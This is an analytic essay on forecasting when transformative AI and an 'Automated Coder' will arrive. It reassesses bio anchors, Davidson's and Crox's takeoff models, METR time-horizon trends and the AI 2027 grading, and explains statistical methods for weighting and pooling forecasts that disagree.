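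*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares the inputs to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's estimates for 2020 to 2025. Cotra was about right on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She ignored the growing length of training runs, which was a smaller mistake. Her serious error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's estimate is about 200%, or a tripling each year.

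According to the retrospective, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year under Cotra's assumptions and 10.7-fold a year in Epoch's data, and the total growth needed was about 10¹²-fold. The table shows the approximate effect of the errors, assuming constant growth from mid-2020.

| Inputs | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
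| Cotra's, with algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Epoch's | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected the fall in the price of computation to slow. But in the table, correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by more than eight years, and correcting everything else as well brings it forward by just over one more.

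Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model. The amount fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative system that nobody has built.

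With the unadjusted 68%, the simplified calculation gives 2038. Cotra's judgement accounts for nearly four years of the error, and the choice of data explains most of the rest. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and she expected many readers to change it.

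The corrected figure is uncertain because it depends on the task used to measure efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 2.5-fold a year, based on matching GPT-2, would give late 2034 instead of 2033.

The model's structure has held up better than this input. AI systems have kept improving as effective compute has grown. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that a new paradigm would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, but the retrospective finds no change that large so far. It treats the faster growth of time horizons since 2024 as too small to matter much on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

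The link between effective compute and a transformative system remains untested. The retrospective argues that Cotra's anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have left to go, but this is based on impression rather than measurement. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet they haven't transformed the economy, which counts against her lowest estimates. But dropping the implausible estimates hardly changes her forecast date, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out.

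Cotra's model was also too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation where it should have used ranges. Its runs therefore left out some of the most important uncertainty. The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed that the result depended on a few weakly supported parameters, including algorithmic progress. A formal sensitivity test on that parameter would have shown readers that a much earlier date was possible.

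### Davidson's model with newer inputs

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach with a feedback term. He explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that capability in his framework rises continuously with training computation and with work on better algorithms. According to Open Philanthropy, which published his full report, he estimated that an AI system able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. In his median simulation, crossing that gap takes three years.

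Sources differ on Davidson's original date for full automation. The retrospective gives a median of 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045, based on many runs with different parameters. John Crox, who updated the model in 2025, started from about 2040.

Crox used Epoch's data to raise the assumed growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year. He also lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ calculations to 2 × 10³². To get the lower figure, he judged that AI systems in late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then applied Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute the remaining tasks would take.

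| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending and algorithmic progress. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

According to the retrospective, Epoch's numbers alone move Davidson's date to 2030, but in Crox's calculation they move it only to late 2034. The rest of the shift depends on his 2.5% figure, which he admitted was hard to base on data. That figure is part of the link because it determines how much effective compute is enough. Calling the update a correction of inputs therefore makes it sound more objective than it was.

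Simple growth also accounts for most of the new date. Crox estimated the effective compute of late-2024 systems at about 10²⁷ calculations. Growing 12-fold a year, it would reach 2 × 10³² in 4.9 years, in late 2029. The full model, which includes the feedback term and rising investment, gives a date only about a year earlier.

We can't yet tell whether Davidson's model had the right structure and only the wrong numbers, because nobody has observed full automation. Hausfather and colleagues could draw that kind of conclusion about old climate models because they knew how much the planet had warmed. The updated date agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but many of them use the same data on computation and algorithms, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. A reviewer who already expects a date near 2030 may also stop looking for errors once the model produces such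 a date.

We can compare some of Crox's predictions with later estimates. In his central scenario, AI systems could do about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025. Kwa's guess for January 2026 was 25% to 50%, but the two may have counted tasks differently, and neither figure is a measurement. Crox also expected the revenue of leading AI companies to grow between 3-fold and 10-fold in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold. This is within Crox's range, but the range was so wide that the result is only weak evidence that the equations are right.

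The update shows that wrong inputs could explain much of why Davidson's original date now looks late. Testing the model's structure would require repeated measurements of the quantities inside it, above all the share of research that AI systems do and how much this speeds up progress.

### METR's line a year later

In its March 2025 paper, METR fit a trend in which AI systems' time horizons doubled about every seven months. For a rough check, we can start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon in February 2025 and use a doubling time of 207 days. The trend then predicts a horizon of about 190 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 346 days later. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, almost four times as long. The trend wouldn't have reached 12 hours until March 2027.

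The starting measurement was made before METR's March 2026 correction and the final one after it, so the comparison isn't exact. The direction of the error is still fairly certain, because even the lowest figure in METR's table of alternative treatments for Opus 4.6, 320 minutes, is well above 190 minutes.

Part of the error may come from METR's change of tasks. The same line gives a horizon of about 104 minutes for August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the forecast was about a quarter too low. The enlarged task set raised that horizon by 55%, to about 212 minutes, or about twice the forecast. A forecaster in March 2025 couldn't have known that METR would change its tasks.

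The forecast failed mainly because the line assumed one growth rate since 2019, but growth had sped up in 2024. As Sarma and colleagues note, METR's paper already contained signs of this. If we use only the rise from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time is 86 days and the forecast for February 2026 is about 16 hours. That is about a third too high, a much smaller error than that of the line from 2019. But those two points come from the later task set, and it is easy to choose them in hindsight. In March 2025, a forecaster would have had little evidence that the faster pace would last.

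The choice of success rate also matters. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used an accelerating curve for 80% horizons, which started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double the first time. We can extend this curve and METR's straight line over the same 346 days, at both success rates.

| Forecast for February 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 207-day doubling | 3.2 hours | 48 minutes |
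| Accelerating curve | 6.8 hours | 102 minutes |
| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | About 71 minutes |

For the 50% horizons, both forecasts are too low, and the accelerating curve is closer. For the 80% horizons, the line is about a third too low and the curve about 44% too high, which is nearly a tie on a logarithmic scale. These results come from only one model, METR's correction also affected 80% horizons, and the curve is only one part of the AI 2027 simulation. Still, someone could cite the 50% horizons to argue that the accelerating curve was more accurate, or the 80% horizons to argue that it overshot.

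Epoch AI's hindcast from September 2024 was more accurate than METR's long-run trend line, though it slightly underestimated the progress that followed. We would expect an underestimate soon after an acceleration, when most of the available data still come from the slower period.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project put specific predictions in AI 2027 so that it could check them later. In early 2026, it graded the predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In a later grading, the figure was about 75%.

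The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computation, so the project averaged within each category and then across categories. Averaging all 15 directly would have raised the score in the first grading from 65% to 75%. The project preferred the lower figure because it was less worried about forecasting computation than about forecasting what AI systems could do with a given amount of it. That choice is reasonable, but both scores come from defensible methods.

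In the scenario, AI systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The project expected computation and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusted the 65% estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Stretching the scenario's timeline is itself a kind of trend extrapolation, because it assumes that later events will be delayed by the same proportion as earlier ones. The 2025 predictions can't test that assumption because they concerned ordinary progress, while the scenario's speed in 2027 comes from AI systems automating research.

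The project judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace. For example, it had expected coding agents to become useful while agents for everyday errands struggled to find users. But it had also expected the leading AI company to be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and the actual lead was at most about two months. These judgements are harder to check than the numbers because the project was assessing its own scenario, and a general description leaves more room for a favourable reading.

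### Forecasts that moved both ways

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026 (FutureSearch, *AI 2027 Update*, 2026). By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. Kokotajlo attributed his change to better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In April, both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because time horizons were growing faster and new coding agents had impressed them.

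The earlier dates were for a superhuman coder and the later ones for the Automated Coder, which is not exactly the same milestone. Some of the change in dates therefore reflects the different definition rather than new evidence about AI progress. The same is true of any change that came from correcting the code error in the original simulation.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped produce the original timelines and was the most cautious contributor, with a median of 2032. Its forecasters expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. During 2025, the other forecasters moved towards that date, which made FutureSearch's caution look justified. In April 2026, the update's author moved his date to 2031.

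He reasoned partly from resemblances between AI 2027 and the news. The scenario had described an AI model that became a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported much the same about Claude Mythos Preview. That foresight is impressive and bears on how dangerous AI systems will be, but it is weaker evidence about when they will replace programmers. Some of the other matches were loose. AI 2027 described individual supporters of AI safety losing influence inside a company, while the US government tried to exclude a whole company, Anthropic, from its contracts. He acknowledged that he couldn't measure how accurate a story was.

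Forecasters ought to respond to evidence, so frequent revision isn't a fault in itself. But if a median moves by a year or more in each direction within about a year, a reader should hesitate to plan around the latest one. The revisions also don't show whether simulation or trend fitting caused the errors, because they changed the equations, the trend and the link.

### What survey forecasters expected

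Unaided judgement is a useful comparison for both methods. Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, scored 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had some experience in the field, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not a typical sample of experts.

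| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
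| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were very accurate on two benchmarks and reasonably close on two more. The RE-Bench result is less certain than it looks because the final score covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The large miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI concluded from respondents' explanations that many had relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extrapolating past scores. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. A simple trend fit might have improved the Cybench forecasts.

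Extrapolation produced revenue forecasts that were too low. The starting value was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct starting value gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome. The error came partly from stale data and partly from unexpectedly fast growth.

The survey also asked for the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, but they did noticeably better on benchmarks. There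 they had long series of past scores to work from, while for the risk ratings they had only a written definition of each level.

In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so its results are no reason to prefer either group's dates. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about full automation, because they disagree about how the two are related. According to Epoch AI, for example, the timelines of Lifland and the AI researcher Ege Erdil differ largely because they disagree about how much can be learned about real work from benchmarks.

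The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has found that experts disagree widely about AI. Sarma and colleagues describe its 2025 panel, in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematical problems. Another quarter gave only 30%. If AI solves one by then, these forecasts would get Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.49, where lower is better.

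In an earlier tournament run by the institute, AI specialists debated the risks of AI with superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. After months of discussion, the two groups still disagreed substantially. Sarma and colleagues see this as a sign that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to distant and unprecedented events.

Group forecasts have also changed a lot. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If forecasters use the available information well, they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. A long run of changes in one direction suggests they responded too slowly to new information, although a run of surprising events could produce the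 same pattern.

### How much a good record proves

Together, these results provide very few independent tests. Nobody has a record of predicting human-level AI, and older predictions offer little help. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them that found no clear difference between predictions by experts and non-experts. It also found that forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

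Having many near-term questions isn't enough to fill the gap, because their outcomes are correlated. Epoch AI notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath are strongly related to scores on the other three benchmarks. If the forecast errors on five benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, their average is only as informative as the average error on about 1.5 independent questions (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6)). A forecaster who expected fast progress in a year when all five benchmarks sped up would look skilled on every one.

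The forecasters aren't independent either. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI companies and people who forecast AI belong to overlapping social networks and share some incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Cotra's and Davidson's models came from the same funder, and Davidson built on Cotra's work. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically tried to reproduce either model or look for its weak points. Crox's update was useful partly because such work is rare.

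A forecast can also influence the outcome. Gordon Moore's observation about computer chips became an industry target, and it stayed accurate partly because chip companies agreed to plan their research around it. AI companies that expect time horizons to keep doubling may likewise invest enough to make that happen. The trend's accuracy would then depend on continued investment, and the trend could fail if the companies changed their plans.

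Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey, which is good evidence that she can predict benchmark scores a year ahead. It is much weaker evidence that she can predict decades ahead when a transformative AI system will arrive. Her 2020 forecast of that date depended on a rate of algorithmic progress that she had little data to estimate.

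## Weighting and combining forecasts that disagree

AI forecasters have few past scores to learn from, so they choose most of their weights by judgement. Statisticians have studied forecast combination for more than fifty years, and their results help show which weights are reasonable and when a single combined date is misleading.

### Weights from errors

Suppose a trend fit gives four years until an Automated Coder arrives, and its error has a standard deviation of 1.5 years. A simulation gives eight years, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The simple average is six years. In 1969, Bates and Granger proposed choosing weights that minimize the variance of the combined error. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit them with starting modern research on the subject.

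If neither forecast is biased and their errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of each forecast's error. This gives 0.444 for the trend and 0.111 for the simulation, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to one. The combined forecast is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 years. Its error has a standard deviation of 1.3 years, slightly lower than the trend's. Equal weights give a standard deviation of 1.7 years, so in this case a simple average is worse than using the trend alone.

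The weights change if the two forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction. With T for the trend, S for the simulation and ρ for the correlation between their errors, the simulation's best weight is

w_S = (σ_T² − ρσ_Tσ_S) / (σ_T² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Tσ_S).

At a correlation of 0.6, the top line is 2.25 − 2.7 = −0.45 and the bottom line is 5.85, so the weight is about −0.08. The combined forecast is 3.7 years, earlier than either forecast. This is less strange than it looks. If both forecasts usually err in the same direction and the simulation errs by more, a simulation far above the trend suggests that both are too high. But the combined error is almost exactly as large as the trend's own, so the simulation adds nothing useful. Its weight reaches zero when

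ρ = σ_T / σ_S = 1.5 / 3 = 0.5,

and it is negative at any higher correlation.

A simulation calibrated to the trend can easily reach that limit. If it inherits the trend's whole error and adds an independent error of its own, the correlation is exactly σ_T/σ_S, and the best weight for the simulation is zero. It should get weight only if it can predict a break in the trend, as the earlier condition for anchored simulations also implied.

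The formula depends on standard deviations that nobody has measured for AI dates. If the trend's stated error leaves out structural breaks and its true standard deviation is 2.5 years, the weights that assume independent errors become 0.59 and 0.41, and the combined forecast moves from 4.8 to 5.6 years.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters who estimate weights from past errors often do worse than those who take a simple average. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. In the M4 contest, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series.

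Most explanations attribute this to errors in the estimated weights. Suppose two forecasts are equally accurate and have independent, normally distributed errors, but the forecaster doesn't know this and estimates the weights from n past outcomes. Her expected squared error is higher than that of a simple average by a fraction 1/(n + 1), which is 17% with five outcomes. If one forecast's typical error is really 30% larger than the other's, equal weights raise the expected squared error only 7% above that of the ideal weights, so she would still do better not to estimate them. In the example above, where one error is twice as large as the other, equal weights raise it by 56%, and ignoring the difference would be a mistake if she knew about it.

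Estimating correlations as well makes the problem worse. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that estimated weights can be further from the true best weights than equal weights are. Bates and Granger suggested ignoring correlations that forecasters can't estimate well, and later studies of many series supported this advice. It concerns correlations calculated from short records. If a modeller has fitted a simulation to METR's trend, we know without calculating anything that the two share errors.

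Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue instead that the puzzle comes from how forecasters usually combine forecasts, and from statistical tests that are too weak to detect when a weighted combination is better. Using daily financial returns, they show that more efficient estimation can remove the puzzle where it is feasible. Their remedy is of little use for forecasting the Automated Coder, because there are no past outcomes from which to estimate the weights, whereas daily returns provide thousands.

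Weighting can't help if every forecast is wrong in the same direction. The straight line and the accelerating curve both predicted 50% horizons that were too short for February 2026, so any average of the two was worse than the curve alone. For the 80% horizon, averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives 70 minutes, almost exactly the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The average did well there because the estimate happened to lie between the two forecasts.

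### Simulations with the same ancestors

Several AI simulations build on earlier ones, so agreement among three of them doesn't amount to three independent pieces of evidence. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model and GATE took their method of setting the required computation from Cotra's biological anchors, then added the automation of research. The AI Futures Model kept effective compute but used an extrapolation of METR's trend instead of the comparison with the brain. Kwa then simplified the AI Futures Model.

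Theory supports giving less weight to closely related forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that if all the forecasts are expected to perform equally well, the best fixed weights maximise the expected disagreement among them. Equal performance is arguably a reasonable default when nobody knows which forecast is better. Suppose simulations A and B have errors with a correlation of 0.9, trend fit C has errors independent of both, and all three are equally accurate. The best weights are about 0.26 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.49 for C, rather than one third each, so the two simulations together get only slightly more weight than C. Climate scientists apply the same principle when they give less weight to models that resemble each other.

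Some pairs of forecasts share fewer sources of error than others. Kwa's model doesn't take time horizons as input, so an error in METR's measurements would affect the straight-line extrapolation and the original AI Futures Model but not his model. Combining his model with the extrapolation is therefore more informative than combining the extrapolation with a simulation calibrated to it. An unexpected fall in chip supply would still make both his model's forecast and the extrapolation too early.

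Dropping a model because it has added nothing so far would be rash. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which a location shift makes a previously useless forecast the best one, while the previously best forecast fails badly. An AI simulation that has merely reproduced the trend might likewise become the best forecast if computation slowed, provided it represents computation well. That possibility is a reason to keep the simulation at a small weight, but the error formula can't supply this weight because it uses only average past errors.

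### Pooling probabilities

The methods above produce a single date, but most AI forecasters publish a probability for each year. There are two common ways to combine these probabilities. A linear pool averages them. If one forecaster gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and another gives 5%, the average with equal weights is 37.5%. A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of 26% in this example.

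The difference is easier to see in the example of four and eight years. The table uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 throughout and treats both forecasts as normal distributions.

| Method | Average date | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates and Granger, independent errors | 4.8 years | 1.3 years | 0.9% |
| Linear pool | 4.8 years | 2.5 years | 10% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.2 years | 1.6 years | 1% |

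Bates and Granger treat the forecasts as two noisy measurements of one date, so combining them reduces the uncertainty. The linear pool treats them as alternatives, so its variance includes the disagreement between them as well as the spread within each. The two methods give chances of 10% and 0.9% from the same forecasts and weights, a difference that matters to someone deciding how long a safety project can take.

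A linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts tends to be underconfident, because it adds their disagreement to ranges that were already wide enough. Wang and colleagues explain that this extra spread helps when the forecasts are too narrow. It helps less when the forecasts are both overconfident and similar, as simulations from one family tend to be. The logarithmic pool stays narrower, but any single forecast can rule out an outcome for the whole pool. If one simulation assigns zero probability to dates before 2028, the pooled probability for those dates is also zero, however small that simulation's weight.

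Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool whose weights are the probabilities that each model is true, updated by how well each predicted the data. It assumes that one of the models is true. Suppose a straight line and an accelerating curve start with equal weights, and each new AI model's horizon is 1.2 times as likely under the curve. After 20 AI models the odds are 38 to 1, and the curve has 97% of the weight, even if both are wrong about the 2030s. With a very large data set, nearly all the weight goes to a single model. In METR's data, however, the competing curves fit about equally well, so the weights would mostly reflect the forecaster's starting beliefs.

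Stacking chooses the weights that would have given the combined forecast the best score on past outcomes the models hadn't seen, without assuming that one of the models is true. Several wrong models can keep substantial weights if their errors offset each other. But stacking needs many outcomes. Wang and colleagues report that weights chosen to maximise past scores did badly in small samples. AI forecasters could stack forecasts of next quarter's time horizon, but the weights would reflect skill at short-term forecasting and provide little evidence about which model handles research automation correctly.

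### When an average date describes no likely future

Bates and Granger's method suits forecasts that differ because of noise, but AI forecasts often differ because they are based on different assumptions about how AI progress works. Suppose that if automated research strongly speeds up progress, an Automated Coder will arrive in about three years, with a standard deviation of 0.7 years. If it doesn't, the wait will be about nine years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. A forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely could report the average, six years. Yet the chance of an arrival between five and seven years from now would be only about 4%.

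A mixture of scenarios keeps the two possibilities separate. It is a linear pool whose weights are the probabilities of each world, not measures of past accuracy. The six-year average would reassure someone who needs five years to prepare, but under the mixture they have roughly even odds of being too late. The forecaster can also update the mixture as time passes. The average date has no comparable rule, because we can't observe whether we live in an average of two worlds. With the mixture, if three years pass without an Automated Coder, the probability of the slow world rises from 50% to about 67%, and after five years it is above 99%.

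The mixture still needs a probability for strong feedback, which is as hard to estimate as any other parameter here. Forecasters should also avoid counting a scenario twice. If a simulation's runs already include both strong and weak feedback, pooling it with a separate fast scenario gives strong feedback extra weight.

Real forecasts of dates are skewed even without separate scenarios. The AI Futures Project's forecasters explained on their blog that uncertainty may grow if dates appear to move later, partly because computation and research staff would be growing more slowly by then. A few very late dates can pull an average far from the median, so pooling probabilities is safer than averaging dates.

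### How AI forecasters choose weights

In 2023, Epoch AI published one of the few explicit sets of weights. Its staff reviewed five models for forecasting transformative or general AI, and each person estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Cotra's biological anchors model received half the weight and had a median date of 2052. Davidson's method, which relies mainly on how long researchers have tried without success, received 28% and had a median after 2100. The linear pool of all five models had a median of 2089.

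Epoch AI staff also weighted five forecasts by individuals or groups, according to how well calibrated they thought each would be. They gave the largest weight, 40%, to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records on other questions. They combined the five forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, which gave a median of 2045. One of the five was Cotra's own updated forecast, derived from the same biological anchors model that led the other list, so combining the two lists would have counted her model twice.

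Epoch AI warned that the review's results depended on the weights and even more on the method of combination. For example, a model that extrapolates past research insights had a weight of only 3% and a median after the year 3000. In a weighted average of the medians, that model would make the result at least 27 years later than if its median had been 2100. Averaging the probabilities instead limits the model's effect to at most 3 percentage points on the chance of AI by any given year. The review is now mainly of historical interest because all five models had medians of 2052 or later, so no set of weights could have produced the dates near 2030 that many forecasters now favour.

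More recent forecasters often start from one simulation and adjust its output. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He also moved the 90% confidence date from 2062 to 2085.

He did this because the AI 2027 simulation had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder when his own median was 2030, and he later thought 2030 was closer to the truth. But no superhuman coder has arrived, so this only compares one of his opinions with another. In April 2026, he used newer data to revise his median to about a year and a half sooner, close to the model's estimate before his adjustment. It is sensible to allow for unknown errors, but they can lie in either direction, so widening the range is easier to justify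 than shifting its median, unless the forecaster can name an omission, such as the data shortage, that would cause delay.

Kokotajlo did the former. His intuition was that an Automated Coder was no more than five years away, and he had some reason to trust it, since his largely intuitive scenario for the years up to 2026 had held up well. He still mostly followed the model, because he thought his intuition was probably wrong where the two differed. He didn't trust the model very much, but wrote that there "isn't any single other method I trust more". He kept the model's median and raised the chances of both very early and very late dates. A linear pool with a second, much vaguer forecast would have had a similar effect.

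Halstead's adjustment in August 2026 was also a kind of pooling. He lowered his model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He would have got roughly the same numbers by giving 11% to 14% weight to a scenario in which no Automated Coder arrives by 2035.

### Three anchors in one model

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project combined its forecasts from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, giving uplift the most weight. Uplift is more firmly linked to the Automated Coder and seems to grow more nearly exponentially as effective compute increases. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift. Revenue is also easy to measure, but it is a weaker indicator of coding ability, and the project expects revenue growth to slow.

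In December 2025, Kokotajlo had already called uplift a better trend to extrapolate, though he lacked the data to do it, so this preference for uplift wasn't a way of getting a desired date.

All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had chosen the parameters without calculating the results, so he was struck that the anchors agreed "independently" and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than "independently" suggests, because the three runs use the same model and the same forecasts of computation and staff, and the same person chose their parameters. The project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

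If the errors of the three anchors have a correlation of 0.7, their average is equivalent to about 1.25 independent forecasts, by the formula used earlier for correlated benchmarks. Averaging then reduces the typical error by about 11%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. The 0.7 is a guess, but it seems more realistic than zero.

Sharing a model hasn't made the forecasters agree. In the comments on the August update by Lifland and colleagues, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for an AI system that matches top human experts hadn't drawn closer together as the predicted dates approached. Lifland called this somewhat concerning, and Kokotajlo wanted to discuss it more within the group. Another reader preferred a variety of views without pressure to conform. The theory of combining forecasts supports this preference, because averaging is less useful when forecasters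 converge out of politeness. They would do better to find the parameter that causes the gap and agree on what measurement would change it.

In its later Q3.5 update, the project cited METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. That estimate is a better reason to change a forecast than agreement among the three anchors, because it comes from outside the model.

### Diagnosing one disagreement

Before choosing weights, a forecaster can find out what two forecasts disagree about. The straight line from the first section reaches a one-month horizon in mid-2027. Kwa's simulation for METR, with every parameter at the middle of its range, has AI systems doing 99% of AI research tasks in early 2033, about five and a half years later.

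The two dates are for different events. A one-month horizon at 50% success is far short of what a company would need to dismiss its programmers. Kokotajlo's requirement in April 2026 was an 80% horizon of one year. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours, so reaching one year would take 9.4 more doublings, which puts the trend line there in summer 2029. Kwa's 99%, however, covers nearly all research, including work that isn't coding. If we assume an Automated Coder corresponds to 95% of research tasks, the same rough step-by-step calculation as before gives spring 2030.

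| Comparison | Straight line | Simulation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates as first stated | Mid-2027 | Early 2033 | 5½ years |
| Both converted to an Automated Coder | Summer 2029 | Spring 2030 | About 9 months |

Most of the gap between the forecasts comes from their different targets, but the conversion between targets is uncertain. Using a threshold of 90% of tasks instead of 95% would give a date of early 2029. Studying which tasks remain when AI systems can do 90% of the research, and whether those tasks still need programmers, could therefore help narrow the disagreement.

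Varying the trend line's doubling time across its interval of 102 to 154 days moves its date from November 2028 to March 2030. In the simulation, using 2.5-fold instead of 5-fold annual growth in software efficiency makes the date about 17 months later, if effective compute grows steadily. Either change is larger than the remaining gap between the two forecasts. The forecasts also use different growth rates for computation after 2029, but this makes little difference because both dates are so close to 2029.

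**Measurement.** The 80% horizon could be an eighth of METR's figure or twice that figure, which moves the trend line's date between spring 2029 and August 2030. The type of task can matter even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but 90% horizons of only hours or days. A trend line through those 50% horizons would already have passed the one-year mark, though no company is ready to dismiss its programmers. The simulation has a similar weakness. Kwa guesses that AI systems could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, and his date moves by about fifteen months across that range.

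If effective compute kept growing at its January 2026 rate, the simulation would reach 95% in late 2029, a few months after the straight line. Diminishing returns and slower growth of labour and computation delay that date, while the feedback term brings it forward by about four months, leaving a net delay of about six months. Making each doubling on the line take 10% less time than the last has a larger effect, moving the line's date from summer 2029 to mid-2028. The important structural dispute is therefore whether the time horizon grows superexponentially, which it does not do in either the simulation or the straight line.

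The weights matter much less once both forecasts have the same target. Going from equal weights to 0.8 for the trend line and 0.2 for the simulation would move the combined date by about 20 months using the dates as first stated, but by less than three months after the dates are converted to a common target.
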